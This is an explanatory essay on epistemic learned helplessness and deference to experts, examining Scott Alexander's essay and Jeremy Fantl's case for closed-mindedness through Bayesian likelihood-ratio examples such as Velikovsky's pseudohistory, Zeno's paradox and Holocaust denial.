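# Epistemic learned helplessness and deference to experts as answers to arguments one cannot refute

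## Arguments that convince whether or not they are true

People who adopt the policy of epistemic learned helplessness stop judging arguments, and stop changing their minds because of them, in fields where they know they cannot tell good arguments from bad. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander named the policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). A related policy, deference, means believing what the experts on a question believe because they believe it. The philosopher Michael Huemer defends deference as usually better than judging the arguments oneself. Both policies are responses to the fact that a clever enough arguer can make a false claim look proven to someone who lacks the knowledge to find the flaw. This problem is much older than computers, but it now also affects people who have to weigh arguments about the dangers of AI, or who take advice from AI systems that argue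 better than they do.

Alexander encountered such arguments in the books of Immanuel Velikovsky, a Russian-born psychoanalyst who tried to rewrite ancient history. In *Worlds in Collision* (1950), Velikovsky claimed that Venus left Jupiter as a comet and passed close to the Earth around the fifteenth century BC. In *Ages in Chaos* (1952), he claimed that the histories of Egypt and of the Israelites are misaligned by five centuries. Alexander read *Ages in Chaos* when he was young and found it so obviously correct that he could barely bring himself to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, they seemed devastating. Replies to those rebuttals convinced him of Velikovsky's case again, and he changed his mind several more times as he read further responses from each side.

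Velikovsky impressed many other readers too. *Worlds in Collision* stayed popular for thirty years, and one reader recalls, on a page about Velikovsky at the Linda Hall Library, a science library, feeling "awed and impressed" on a first reading in the late 1960s. It is also unclear how far the rebuttals deserved to persuade people. The astronomer Carl Sagan complained in 1977, in a passage that velikovsky.info's *Carl Sagan* reproduces, that the critics rarely addressed Velikovsky's central points and seemed not to have read him carefully. (The site is devoted to Velikovsky, which helps explain its choice of passage.) Sagan (1980) did engage with Velikovsky's arguments, in *A Scientist Looks at Velikovsky's "Worlds in Collision"*, for readers of a magazine on biblical archaeology. But if he was right about the other critics, some of the rebuttals that struck the young Alexander as devastating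 may not have addressed Velikovsky's main points.

Alexander got out of this by reading other cranks. Several were almost as gifted as Velikovsky, and all offered evidence that looked insurmountable, but their theories contradicted one another. They explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or a meteor's tidal waves, and it could not be all of these. Most of the theories therefore had to be false, yet each had felt practically proven. Alexander concluded that he was "just gullible in the field of ancient history". A novice can make this inference because it requires no knowledge of the ancient Near East. It shows that the reader's sense of proof is unreliable, but leaves open whether Velikovsky or one of his rivals happened to be right.

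Years later Alexander told a similar story in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*. As a teenager he had believed in a version of Atlantis after reading Graham Hancock's *Fingerprints of the Gods*. Again the rival books contradicted one another, with some placing Atlantis in the Atlantic and others in the Pacific or Antarctica. But here he also credits his change of mind partly to reading some history and learning enough geology to see how natural processes can leave rock that looks artificial. He is also angry with the sceptics, who called believers stupid and racist and never explained the underwater "pyramids" he had dived to see.

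### The essay's argument

Alexander wrote the essay after a friend in business complained that he could not find recruits with the basic skill of believing arguments, which meant accepting the conclusion of a valid argument even if they disliked it. The friend thought that much of the point of the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that teaches reasoning skills, was to find or create people who would believe something once someone had proved it to them. Alexander nodded along, but a few hours later he decided that this would be a terrible idea.

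Alexander's reason is that people vary enormously in their skill at arguing. On most topics, he thinks he could leave the average high-school dropout able to say only that his points all fit together but she just knows he is wrong. Experts could do the same to him in their own fields. If she followed the friend's rule, any politician, crooked businessman or smooth-talking boyfriend could argue her into anything. So she protects herself by never letting anyone talk her into a belief that sounds "weird", which Alexander calls the correct defence. He also recognises that this defence can keep out true beliefs, since in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work.

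He supports the policy with one remark about probability, which takes three terms to explain. Someone wakes up and wonders whether it rained in the night. Her credence is how probable she thinks rain is, from 0 to 1, and her prior is her credence before she sees new evidence, say 0.3. She looks out and sees a wet pavement. The pavement would be wet 95 times in 100 if it rained, and perhaps 5 times in 100 if it stayed dry, because a neighbour had washed his car. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if it rained divided by its probability if it didn't, which here is 19. Multiplying her prior odds of 3 to 7 by 19 gives odds of 57 to 7, or a new credence of about 0.89. But if a street-cleaning lorry hoses down the road every night, the pavement will be wet whether or not it rained. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and her credence should stay at 0.3 however wet the pavement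 looks.

In pseudohistory, Alexander finds false arguments just as convincing as true ones. If so, his being convinced is no evidence that an argument is true, and he should stick with his prior. (Whether real arguments ever have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 is a separate question.) He says that when someone brings him a good argument about the Early Bronze Age, he will nod, agree that it makes complete sense, and refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that it is right. His reasoning doesn't support that refusal, because even a prior of 0.02 leaves some possibility that the argument is right.

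Alexander limits how far he applies the policy to himself. In Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the lightly edited version he put on his later blog in June 2019, he trusts his own reason in most cases other than "infamously deceptive arguments in fields I know little about". The exception covers only fields that he is ignorant of and where skilled deceivers are common. He would have other people apply the policy much more widely. He thinks "taking ideas seriously", meaning following an argument wherever it leads and then living by it, is the wrong strategy for 99% of people 99% of the time, and at best the last skill to learn, after all the skills that help one tell which ideas are correct.

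Several readers of the 2013 version thought Alexander had made it too broad, even for himself. One, who had some mathematical training, said that judging strange claims isn't that hard, since one can read Wikipedia and one scholarly paper, look at the sample size, count how many separate things have to be true at once, and check the arithmetic. Another answered that he knew people with science doctorates who sounded just as sure of themselves and thought global warming was a hoax. A third, Chris Hallquist, had followed the creationism debate through replies and counter-replies and found that it eventually becomes clear who is right. Alexander replied that evolution is a special case, because he had started out nearly certain of it and because a community of capable people, some of them experts, rebuts creationist arguments point by point, whereas historians rarely bother to rebut pseudohistorians.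 If that is right, a reader's chances of judging an argument correctly depend less on how clever he is than on whether someone competent has published the answer.

### The supporting cases

Alexander's first examples are arguments that even very clever people don't live by. Nick Bostrom's simulation argument gives reasons to think that we may well be living in a computer simulation. According to the doomsday argument, our place in the sequence of human births implies that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise expect. In Pascal's Mugging, a stranger promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance he is honest seems to justify handing over one's wallet. Alexander writes on Slate Star Codex that he has never heard a coherent argument against any of the three, nor met anyone who fully accepts them and lives accordingly. The closest case he knows of, secondhand, is a man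 who took up fundamentalist religion because of Pascal's Wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes belief in God the best bet even if God is unlikely to exist.

These cases are weaker than they look. One reader immediately replied that the doomsday argument fails under a rival assumption about how to reason from one's own existence. Another said that the simulation argument had raised his confidence in its conclusion from about 0 to about 60% but had not changed his life, because he could not see what he should do differently. When a conclusion has no obvious consequences, carrying on as before is poor evidence that someone has rejected it.

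Alexander's next example is terrorists. He cites a study without naming it ("Someone did a study") that found them disproportionately well-off and college-educated, many of them engineers. He accepts the usual explanation, that engineering teaches a black-and-white view of the world, but adds that a sufficiently smart engineer has never been misled by an argument above his skill level, so when he hears a good argument for terrorism, he thinks he ought to become a terrorist.

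The evidence supports the first half of this fairly well. For *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, Gambetta and Hertog (2009) collected the names of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. Of the 284 whose education they could trace, 69% had been in higher education, at a time when about 12% of young people in the Arab world enrolled. They knew the subject for 178, of whom 78 (44%) had studied engineering, compared with 18% of male students in the countries concerned. The evidence for "well-off" is weaker. Among 265 jihadists based in the West, they could confirm higher education for only 33, and most of the men came from the lower or lower middle class. Engineers were still 13 of the 22 whose subject was known.

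The second half is Alexander's guess, which the research doesn't test. Gambetta and Hertog attribute the pattern to two causes working together. One is frustrated ambition. Engineering is among the most selective degrees in the Middle East, but from the 1970s its graduates entered economies that had no suitable work for them. The other is a temperament marked by a dislike of ambiguity and a leaning towards order and religion. In a 1984 survey of American academics, 46% of the male engineers were both conservative and religious, compared with 11% of the social scientists. In a Good Authority interview about their later book, Gambetta and Hertog added a strong need for "closure", meaning certainty and unambiguous answers. They also rejected the idea that the groups recruit engineers simply to make bombs, since only 15% of the engineers whose role they could identify did so.

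Alexander's explanation does not fit some of the pattern. If engineers were simply unable to resist clever arguments, they should have fallen for Marxist ones too, yet the violent left in Europe, Japan and Latin America had almost no engineers. Saudi engineers are presumably no better at resisting rhetoric than Egyptian ones, but they could find good jobs, and only 2 of 20 Saudi militants with a known degree were engineers. The only evidence Gambetta and Hertog cite that bears directly on arguments is a British intelligence dossier, which described recruiters looking for students who were inquisitive but easily swayed by extremist reasoning. Militant engineers are also a minuscule share of all engineers, and while Gambetta and Hertog explain why the profession is over-represented, they do not try to explain why these particular engineers joined.

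Doctors are at the other end of Alexander's scale. He once heard someone complain that doctors ignore exciting new studies and, almost immediately afterwards, that 50 to 90% of medical studies are wrong. Alexander thinks the second complaint explains the first. Medicine has its own equivalents of Velikovsky, who trace every illness to an obscure chemical in a little-known metabolic pathway and sound convincing to anyone outside the subfield. So doctors trust no new claim until it has survived repeated trials and meta-analyses, and they leave the evaluation to institutions set up for it. This is the best of his cases because doctors have those institutions to replace individual judgement, while the dropout who refuses whatever sounds weird has only her upbringing.

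But it also shows where the policy stops working. In a passage he cut from the 2019 version, Alexander describes *Good Calories, Bad Calories*, an attack on mainstream diet advice, as terrifying. It made a strong case that the medical establishment can be very wrong, and he had no good way to tell whether he was reading another Velikovsky or a justified critic.

Alexander concludes that people who never learn the helplessness are more likely to become terrorists, Velikovskians or homeopaths, but that they are also the only ones who can discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is false and press the point until ordinary people will consider it. He is glad that such people exist and that most people are not like them, and he says that learned helplessness is usually a useful "social safety valve". A reader objected that ordinary people already err too far towards refusal. Alexander answered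 that making them more open to arguments would produce many new terrorists and homeopaths for each person it improved, but this was a guess, since neither of them had data.

### Four ways to respond

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the accepted Egyptian chronology is off by centuries. She then reads *Ages in Chaos* and can't find anything wrong with it. She can respond in one of four ways.

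- She can accept the argument, and her credence goes up towards 1. This is what the friend in business wanted from his recruits.
- She can keep her prior of 0.05. This is refusal in the strict sense.
- She can suspend judgement and hold no view. Hallquist said he finds this easy when he has no time to read the replies. In a later post on conspiracy theories, Astral Codex Ten recommends something close to it: if an idea seems overwhelming from the inside and crankish from the outside, one can "walk around with an annoying knot" in one's beliefs.
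- She can adopt the experts' view. If Egyptologists put the chance at 0.001, so does she, although the only book she has read argues the opposite.

Keeping one's prior belief and adopting the experts' view have nearly the same result when the belief came from schoolbooks that experts wrote. But someone who grew up believing in astrology would keep that belief if she refused to be moved by arguments she could not refute, and would give it up if she deferred to experts.

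Alexander's policy combines keeping one's prior with deferring to experts, but his remark about probability supports only keeping the prior. After reading several rounds of Velikovsky and his critics, he had no settled earlier opinion to return to, and he says he accepted the ideas of "the prestigious people with professorships in Archaeology". A Science 2.0 column, *On Applied Epistemic Helplessness*, also took the essay as a case for siding with mainstream experts. The likelihood ratio of 1 cannot justify deferring to experts. If he can learn nothing from arguments, he cannot learn from them that the professors argue better than the cranks, so he needs some other reason to think the professors are right more often. The essay hardly gives one, beyond his unwillingness to spend thirty years learning the subject himself.

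### What the policy is not

A stubborn person holds on to her opinion because it is hers, even in fields she knows well. Alexander's refusal covers only fields where he has caught himself believing incompatible things, and he had to apply it first to his own opinion by giving up Velikovsky's theories.

Compartmentalisation, which means accepting a conclusion but keeping it away from the rest of one's beliefs and actions, is closer to epistemic learned helplessness. Alexander opened the 2013 version by admitting that he was probably just approaching that familiar idea from a different angle. But the two differ in whether the person accepts the conclusion. Someone who grants that she is probably in a simulation and goes to work as usual has compartmentalised the conclusion, whereas someone who says "good argument" and leaves her credence unchanged has refused it. Alexander's three exotic arguments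 look more like cases of compartmentalisation, and his Bronze Age example is a case of refusal.

The name comes from psychology, where learned helplessness is the passivity of an animal or person after repeated harm it could not control. Psychologists first thought that the subject had learned to give up, and so stayed passive even when it could clearly escape. According to Wikipedia's *Learned helplessness* (2019), later neuroscience reversed this theory, holding that the brain assumes by default that it has no control. Alexander borrows the idea of someone who has lost so often that she stops trying. The laboratory animal's passivity is a failure because it could now escape, but Alexander means a choice, which he thinks is correct as long as the person really cannot tell good arguments from bad.

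## What an argument you cannot refute is worth as evidence

Alexander's remark about probability applies to someone who finds false arguments exactly as convincing as true ones. Few people judge arguments that badly, even arguments about ancient history. A reader who does slightly better learns something from each argument she fails to fault, and she can use probability theory to calculate how much.

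Suppose she gives a 2% chance, or odds of 1 to 49, to the claim that the accepted Egyptian chronology is off by centuries. She then works through a book that argues for the claim, finds each step compelling and can't spot a flaw. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), the philosopher Jeremy Fantl calls such an argument "apparently flawless". He calls an argument misleading if its conclusion is false, whether or not anyone can say where it goes wrong.

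Write AF for "the argument looks flawless to her" and M for "the argument is misleading", and read the upright bar as "given". Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the chance of each possibility once she has read the book:

P(not-M | AF) = P(AF | not-M) × P(not-M) / P(AF)

P(M | AF) = P(AF | M) × P(M) / P(AF)

Dividing one line by the other gets rid of P(AF), and leaves the rule from the example of the wet pavement, that new odds equal the likelihood ratio times old odds:

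P(not-M | AF) / P(M | AF) = [P(AF | not-M) / P(AF | M)] × [P(not-M) / P(M)]

This example uses invented but reasonable figures. It assumes for simplicity that every argument is either sound or misleading, which ignores bad arguments for true conclusions. A sound argument looks flawless to the reader 90% of the time, and in the other 10% of cases she imagines a flaw or fails to follow the argument. How much her credence should rise then depends on how often she misses the flaw in a misleading argument. An Egyptologist might miss it 5% of the time. Her likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.05, or 18, so her odds go from 1:49 to 18:49 and her credence from 2% to about 27%. A novice might miss it 85% of the time. Her ratio is 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, so her credence goes from 2% to 2.1%.

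It may help to imagine 1,000 arguments of this sort, of which 20 are sound.

| | Egyptologist | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Sound arguments that look flawless (of 20) | 18 | 18 |
| Misleading arguments that look flawless (of 980) | 49 | 833 |
| Share of flawless-looking arguments that are sound | 27% | 2.1% |

So the same book, read with the same care, should greatly change the Egyptologist's confidence in its conclusion but barely change the novice's. This supports keeping one's prior, but not Alexander's stronger refusal to admit any possibility that the argument is right. The novice should become very slightly more confident of the conclusion, and her credence could fall to zero only if sound arguments never looked flawless to her.

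Small ratios can also add up. Forty such books, each with a ratio of 1.06, would take her from 2% to about 17% if they were independent tests. They aren't, because the same ignorance makes all of them convincing to her. Each new theory that convinces her, particularly one that contradicts the last, should also raise her estimate of how easily she is fooled, which lowers the ratio for all of them towards 1.

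### Fantl's defence of closed-mindedness

Fantl reasons in much the same way but concludes, more provocatively, that people should often be closed-minded. On his strict "Platonic" conception, someone is open-minded towards an argument only if she meets three conditions. Prejudice, wishful thinking and the like don't set her against it. She doesn't unreasonably skip proper procedures, such as listening to it. And she is willing to be significantly persuaded if she spends real time on it, finds the steps compelling and can't find a flaw. Someone who fails the third condition is closed-minded even if she listens patiently.

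One of his examples concerns the Kennedy assassination. Oswald's rifle took 2.3 seconds to reload and fire, so three shots seem to need 6.9 seconds, but in the official account he had only 5.6. The usual reply is that the time is measured from the first shot, so Oswald needed only 4.6 seconds. Someone who grants every step of this reply and has no answer to it, but insists that it must be wrong somewhere, is closed-minded, even if she is calm and modest and has no stake in the matter.

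By this definition, refusal is a form of closed-mindedness, and Fantl thinks refusing is often correct. His claim is more about knowledge than credence. He argues that someone can still know something is true while dismissing an apparently flawless argument against it. He calls this view forward-looking dogmatism.

The argument begins with what he calls the Principle of Modesty. For any controversial proposition that a layperson knows, there could easily be an apparently flawless argument against it that would convince many people even if they had all her evidence. He adds the clause about her evidence to exclude cases like a murderer learning that the police have found a stranger's fingerprints on his weapon. The prints would persuade a jury, but the jury doesn't have his memory of the killing. On a controversial question, though, clever people have an interest in making convincing arguments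 on both sides, and some of them will use methods the layperson can't check. She shouldn't be surprised to come across such an argument, so it is weak evidence, just as one head is far weaker evidence that a coin is weighted than a thousand heads in a row.

Fantl uses one of the two lines above, P(M | AF) = P(AF | M) × P(M) / P(AF). If misleading arguments look flawless to her as often as arguments in general do, then P(AF | M) equals P(AF), the two cancel, and she can be just as sure as before that the argument is misleading. This holds if sound and misleading arguments look flawless to her equally often, because P(AF) is a weighted average of those two rates. Fantl calls the resulting principle the Inertness of Unsurprising Error. It says that if it would be sufficiently unsurprising for a misleading argument to look flawless to her, then her knowledge can survive its looking flawless.

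Whether the novice keeps her knowledge after finding the argument flawless depends on how unsurprising that is and how far her confidence exceeded the threshold for knowledge. Fantl assumes no fixed threshold, but suppose it is 95%. The novice starts out 98% sure that the book on chronology is misleading. Arguments of this sort look flawless to her 85.1% of the time overall, and misleading ones 85% of the time, so her confidence falls only to 0.98 × 0.85/0.851, or 97.9%. If she knew before, she still knows. The Egyptologist's confidence drops to 73%, so the Egyptologist no longer knows. If the threshold were 98%, the novice would have lost her knowledge too, because she only just had it. Fantl allows for such close calls and claims only that knowledge often can survive.

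So lack of expertise can protect knowledge, a result he calls the epistemic efficacy of amateurism. He applies the same reasoning to the flaws people think they have found. Finding a flaw in an argument is weak evidence against it for someone who finds flaws in nearly every argument, sound or not. For example, a partisan might "find" flaws in 80% of the sound arguments against her side and 90% of the misleading ones. If she had thought an argument was 50% likely to be sound, finding a flaw in it should lower that probability only to 47%.

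Thomas Kelly made a parallel argument in 2005, in a passage that Fantl quotes. Someone who can't find a flaw in an argument has to decide whether the better explanation is that it has none or that she was unable to see it. If her own limits are the better explanation, Kelly says, she should remain unmoved, and this is an unusually modest kind of dogmatism, since it comes from "the weight that one gives to one's own cognitive limitations".

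Kelly seems right about the modesty, but "unmoved" goes too far. In the table, the Egyptologist's failure to find a flaw is still better explained by her own oversight, by 49 cases to 18, but she should have moved from 2% to 27%. For the novice, the count is 833 to 18, so Kelly's advice is close enough.

### Zeno and Holocaust denial

Fantl's standard example of knowledge that survives an argument one cannot refute is the knowledge that things move. Zeno argued in the fifth century BC that a runner can never finish a course, because he must first cover half of it, then half of what remains, and so on without end. Many people can't find the flaw in this argument but still know that runners finish.

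The example does little to support amateurism, though. If someone thought there was one chance in a billion that nothing moves, she could count Zeno's argument as heavily as the Egyptologist counted the book on chronology, with a likelihood ratio of 18, and still put the chance at only 18 in a billion. Her low prior alone explains why she can keep disbelieving the conclusion. Fantl concedes something similar about trick proofs that 1 equals 0. They use school algebra, which most readers handle well enough, so he can't blame a reader's failure to find the flaw on unfamiliar methods. And if such a proof stumped the world's greatest mathematician, she wouldn't have to doubt arithmetic either.

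Holocaust denial is a better test, because the likelihood ratio matters as well as the prior. A denier can build a case from details that only a historian could put in context. Fantl, who isn't a historian, wouldn't be surprised to find such a case that he couldn't fault, and he thinks he would still know that the Holocaust happened. That seems right, because deniers would produce such material whatever the evidence was, a layperson would probably miss the errors, and her belief rests on an enormous body of testimony and scholarship. An expert on the subject would have more reason to be disturbed by an argument he couldn't answer, but he is also much less likely to meet one.

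But the same arithmetic would also protect a Holocaust denier's belief. Suppose a man whose family raised him on denial gives the Holocaust a 2% chance of having happened and can't tell good history from bad. He reads an accurate history, finds nothing wrong with it, and moves to 2.1%. Fantl's principle that you should keep your view if you know it's true doesn't cover him, because nobody can know something false. But he thinks he does know, and he can't use the principle to discover his mistake. The principle is correct, but it doesn't help people who can't already tell whether their view is true.

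### The argument itself as evidence

Having read the argument, the novice also has its premises as evidence. So far she has counted only the fact that the argument looked flawless to her. If the book cites an ancient record of an eclipse that would redate a pharaoh, she now knows about the eclipse. Roger White makes the general point in a passage that Fantl quotes. He says that when he draws a conclusion, his evidence consists in "the premises from which I reasoned", not just in the fact that the conclusion seems right to him.

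Fantl's reply relies on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how good a person's evidence is or how reliably they are judging it. He thinks such evidence can require a person to set the original evidence aside, and he takes his main example from David Christensen. A volunteer in an experiment solves a simple logic puzzle, then learns that the experimenters had given her a drug that leaves 80% of people so impaired that they nearly always get such puzzles wrong. In fact the drug didn't affect her, her reasoning was perfect, and the facts of the puzzle entail her answer. Even so, she should lose most of her confidence, because as far as she can tell there is only about a one in five chance that she was unaffected. She should "bracket" the facts of the puzzle, which means not letting them affect what she believes.

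Someone who brackets an argument can sometimes keep believing its conclusion. In a variant of the case, the drug only makes good arguments seem somewhat better than they are, so a very strong argument seems decisive. A volunteer who has taken it and encounters a seemingly decisive argument should lower her confidence a little but stay fairly confident. Fantl thinks a novice's ignorance works much like the drug. Since she has reason to think she misjudges arguments about pharaohs, she should rely on the fact that this one convinced her, which is weak evidence, and not on the eclipse.

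Some philosophers, including White, think Christensen's verdict undervalues the volunteer's reasoning, which was competent. Fantl can accept this objection because it doesn't apply to the novice, who lacks the training that would make her reasoning competent.

His reply works for the parts of an argument that the reader can't assess, but many arguments also have parts that she can. She can look up a quotation or check an addition, and nothing has impaired her judgement in those steps. So it makes more sense to judge the parts separately than to set the whole argument aside. If the case depends only on a sum she can do herself, she should do it and believe the result.

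Few arguments come down to that, however, because a reader who checks everything on the page still doesn't know what the writer left out. Fantl gives the example of a university that revokes an honorary degree. Critics of the decision point to the recipient's admirable projects, and a reader might confirm every one of them. But her failure to find a flaw wouldn't count for much unless she also knew a good deal about the rest of the recipient's life and work. With a statistical argument, she has to understand the technique it uses and also know which other techniques might have undermined it.

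### Doubting one's own arguments

If a novice sets aside her opponent's argument because she is fallible, it seems she should set aside her own for the same reason. She would be left knowing only that the arguments for and against the claim both look flawless to her, which gives her no reason to prefer either. Fantl therefore needs a "symmetry breaker", a reason for the novice to trust her own evidence that doesn't also apply to her opponent's.

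Fantl considers the motives of the people making the argument. If a cigarette company pays for research that finds smoking harmless, it is natural to discount it. Fantl is inclined to agree with doing so, at least in some cases, but admits he has no decisive argument for it, because the quality of an argument doesn't seem to depend on who paid for it.

He also considers ranking perception above theory, which would explain why seeing an object move outweighs Zeno's argument that motion is impossible. But when the audience at a magic show sees a rabbit appear from nowhere, it rightly trusts its general theory about rabbits over what it saw.

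The "here-we-go-again" induction, as Fantl calls it, is more tempting. If a conclusion has a long record of attracting convincing arguments that later failed, perhaps one can discount the next argument for it without finding the error. Josephine Ross argued this way about same-sex marriage in 2002, noting that its opponents appealed to the welfare of children and future generations, as opponents of interracial marriage had before them. Fantl finds her argument convincing and would like to accept some version of the general rule, but he sees that it would justify too much. Opponents of abortion can say that its defenders deny the full humanity of foetuses as slaveholders denied that of slaves, and dismiss the defenders' arguments on that basis. And since many well-supported scientific theories have turned out to be false, a similar induction would let anyone dismiss current science.

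Alexander's inference from the rival theories of Noah's Flood is more likely to work, because he was counting his own errors in one field. He didn't have to decide which conclusions resemble each other, a decision that will lead people with opposite politics to find opposite patterns.

Fantl settles on expertise. A misleading argument can easily look flawless to someone who lacks the background knowledge or skill to assess the kind of evidence it uses, while her own belief may rest on a kind of evidence she handles well. His test is whether that kind of evidence could give her knowledge on its own. For example, someone who accepts human-caused global warming because climate scientists agree on it is relying on testimony, which she has had to weigh all her life. If a maverick scientist shows her a technical case against it, she can discount his case without discounting the testimony, because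 she has never learned to weigh technical evidence.

This breaks the tie only if her own case rests on evidence she is good at judging. It doesn't help two amateurs trading temperature graphs, or someone who believes that no mammal has 37 legs merely because nobody has ever seen one. If that person then sees one, she can't dismiss the sighting as an unfamiliar kind of evidence, because her belief depended on the absence of such sightings. People may also be worse at judging testimony than they suppose. Fantl cites Stanford researchers who in 2016 tested how well students, from middle school to college, judged online sources. The researchers were "taken aback" by how poorly prepared the students were.

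On most technical questions, expert opinion is what justifies most novices in keeping a prior belief despite an argument they can't refute. Suppose a layperson believes that no contradiction can be true. She reads the philosopher Graham Priest, who argues that some contradictions are true, and she can't find a flaw in his argument. If she knows that most logicians have read him and remain unconvinced, she has a good reason to keep her belief. If she doesn't know this, she can rely only on her sense that the principle is obvious, and her confidence looks much less secure.

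Fantl would disagree. He thinks a strong sense of obviousness can itself produce knowledge, perhaps because it sums up a lifetime of experience. That is plausible for the belief that nobody can read minds, which we test constantly in daily life, but less so for esoteric subjects, where a novice's experience has not given her a representative sample of the evidence.

### What the novice owes to the expert's failure

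Suppose that a novice and an Egyptologist both know that the accepted chronology is right, and neither can refute a book that argues against it. Amateurism has the awkward consequence that the Egyptologist loses her knowledge while the novice, who understands less, keeps hers. The novice might wonder why she is entitled to keep her confidence only because she never studied the subject.

Part of the answer is that if she had studied, she would probably have found the flaw. On the figures above, she should expect an Egyptologist who reads the book to find a flaw about 93% of the time. Her confidence therefore rests on a prediction about what experts would say, which she can often check by asking one. If she learns that a competent Egyptologist couldn't fault the book either, she has the same evidence as the Egyptologist, and her credence should also rise to about 27%. Fantl accepts that an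 argument deserves more attention from everyone when an expert has failed to refute it. The novice can't ignore an expert's failure as reasonably as she can ignore her own.

### Evidence one has not read

A person may also know about arguments that she has never examined. Nathan Ballantyne calls this the problem of unpossessed evidence, and Fantl discusses a case from Ballantyne's 2015 paper on it. Fifteen years ago, a woman thought carefully about government spending and economic growth and had a good rationale for her view. Then she became busy with a family and a job. She now searches Google and the journal archive JSTOR and finds hundreds of articles and books on the question, some of which evidently challenge her view. Her old rationale still seems perfectly right to her. Ballantyne thinks that in many such cases the belief is no longer rational. It could still be rational if she had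 a reason to distrust the new work, as with research paid for by a cigarette company, or if her own evidence settled the question, but he thinks people rarely have evidence that strong on controversial questions in economics or philosophy.

Fantl believes that knowledge survives more often than this. He says someone only casually acquainted with the evidence can know that vaccines don't cause autism, despite all the anti-vaccine literature she hasn't read.

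Both verdicts seem right for their own examples, and the likelihood ratio explains why. Opponents of vaccines would have written a great deal whether or not vaccines were safe, so their literature is weak evidence that vaccines are unsafe. Economists are trained to catch one another's mistakes, and if the woman's old view had been correct, fewer of them would presumably have challenged it. She can't tell how much to change her view without reading their arguments, but she should be less confident than she was fifteen years ago.

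The mere existence of an argument can therefore count against a belief, even for someone who can't assess the argument. Fantl illustrates this with a case inspired by Todd Dilling's work. A surgeon tells an injured worker that his wrist is fractured. In the company doctor's office, the worker sees his X-ray, with the bone circled and the note "No visible fracture", and he can't see one either. He doesn't know how to read X-rays, but he should become less sure of the fracture, because he wouldn't have expected such an X-ray if the bone were broken. If he had been certain beforehand that the company doctor would produce something to persuade him that his wrist was fine, whether or not it was, the X-ray should hardly change his confidence.

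### The dogmatism paradox

An argument that Gilbert Harman discussed in 1973, and that philosophers usually credit to Saul Kripke, leads to the absurd conclusion that someone who knows a claim is true may ignore all later evidence against it. If a woman knows that Tom stole a book, then any evidence of his innocence is misleading, and she can work that out in advance. People should surely disregard evidence they know to be misleading, so she may ignore any evidence of his innocence that turns up later.

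On Harman's standard solution, the new evidence can destroy her knowledge. Before any alibi appears, she knows that an alibi would be misleading. Once one appears, she may no longer know that Tom is guilty, and then she doesn't know that the alibi is misleading either. Suppose she was 98% sure of his guilt, and a shopkeeper with no stake in the matter reports seeing Tom across town at the time. If the shopkeeper would be nine times as likely to say this if Tom were innocent as if he were guilty, her credence in his guilt should fall to about 84%. If the report comes from Tom's mother, who would have said it whether or not he was guilty, the credence can stay at 98%.

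Fantl accepts this solution and thinks his own view is compatible with it. The paradox involves evidence that nobody had reason to expect, such as the shopkeeper's. The arguments he wants to dismiss are more like the mother's.

In the second half of his book, however, he argues that someone who knows an argument to be misleading often shouldn't hear it out. This is harder to accept. The woman still knows that Tom is guilty when the shopkeeper begins to speak, so she could keep her knowledge by leaving the room. But if she can weigh testimony properly, listening takes only a few minutes and may correct a mistake. Staying away makes more sense for a novice who suspects that an argument will convince her whatever she resolves beforehand, as each new round of the Velikovsky dispute convinced the young Alexander.

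Someone who refuses to be moved by an argument can also carry on the conversation. Fantl worries that people who do this will either put others off by admitting that nothing could change their minds, or deceive them by hiding it. Miriam Schleifer McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, is more optimistic. She agrees that people are rarely obliged to be open-minded about claims they know to be false. In her example, a friend loses his job, spends months at home on social media and starts repeating parts of the QAnon conspiracy theory. A listener can ask how he came to believe it and hear his answer without pretending to be persuadable, just as one can express concern about a friend's heroin use without pretending to be open to its benefits. McCormick thinks the listener also runs less risk of being talked out of what she knows, because her attention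 is on the friend and not on the merits of the theory.

She recognises that her comparison is imperfect. The friend probably thinks the conversation is a joint inquiry, and he might not take part if he knew it wasn't. She replies that one can hold something back without deceiving anyone, and that he might well share the aim if someone described it to him as regaining his autonomy. Whether a friend would share that aim will depend on the person.

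### When the ratio is near 1, and how to measure it

Whether a reader should refuse to be moved by an argument depends on a ratio that varies with the reader and the subject. The ratio is close to 1 when the argument relies on facts or methods she hasn't learned, and each further kind of evidence adds to what she must know to catch an error. It is also close to 1 when the person making the argument cares more about convincing her than about being right, especially if he could pick it from many arguments because it persuades people. It is higher when the argument is short, when she can check the steps herself, or when capable critics have had every chance to answer it and she has read what they said.

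A writer can deliberately raise the ratio by presenting the other side's case in full, and Fantl thinks this is a neglected reason to do so. A reader who has worked through serious objections learns what errors in that field look like. If she still can't find a flaw in the writer's argument, her failure is stronger evidence that the argument is sound than it would have been at the start. But this depends on the writer choosing the objections honestly, because a reader who has seen only weak ones may feel just as well trained.

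A reader can roughly measure her own ratio. Reading rival cranks lets her estimate one half of it, the rate at which misleading arguments look flawless to her. Suppose she reads five books with mutually exclusive theories of the Flood, and four of them convince her. At most one of the five theories is true. If it is among the four that convinced her, then she was convinced by three of the four false ones, and in any other case the share is higher. So false theories of this kind convinced her at least 75% of the time. Five books are a very small sample, and famous crank books are probably more convincing than most, but the next one someone presses on her is likely to be more convincing than most too.

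She also needs to know how often sound arguments look flawless to her, which cranks' arguments can't show. She could estimate this from disputes that experts have since settled. A friend might collect 20 arguments for positions that won and 20 for positions that lost, all from one field and written while the dispute was still open, leaving out any whose outcome she already knows. She reads them without being told which are which and notes the ones she can't fault. If she can't fault 17 of the first group and 14 of the second, her ratio is about 1.2, though with so few arguments the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.7.

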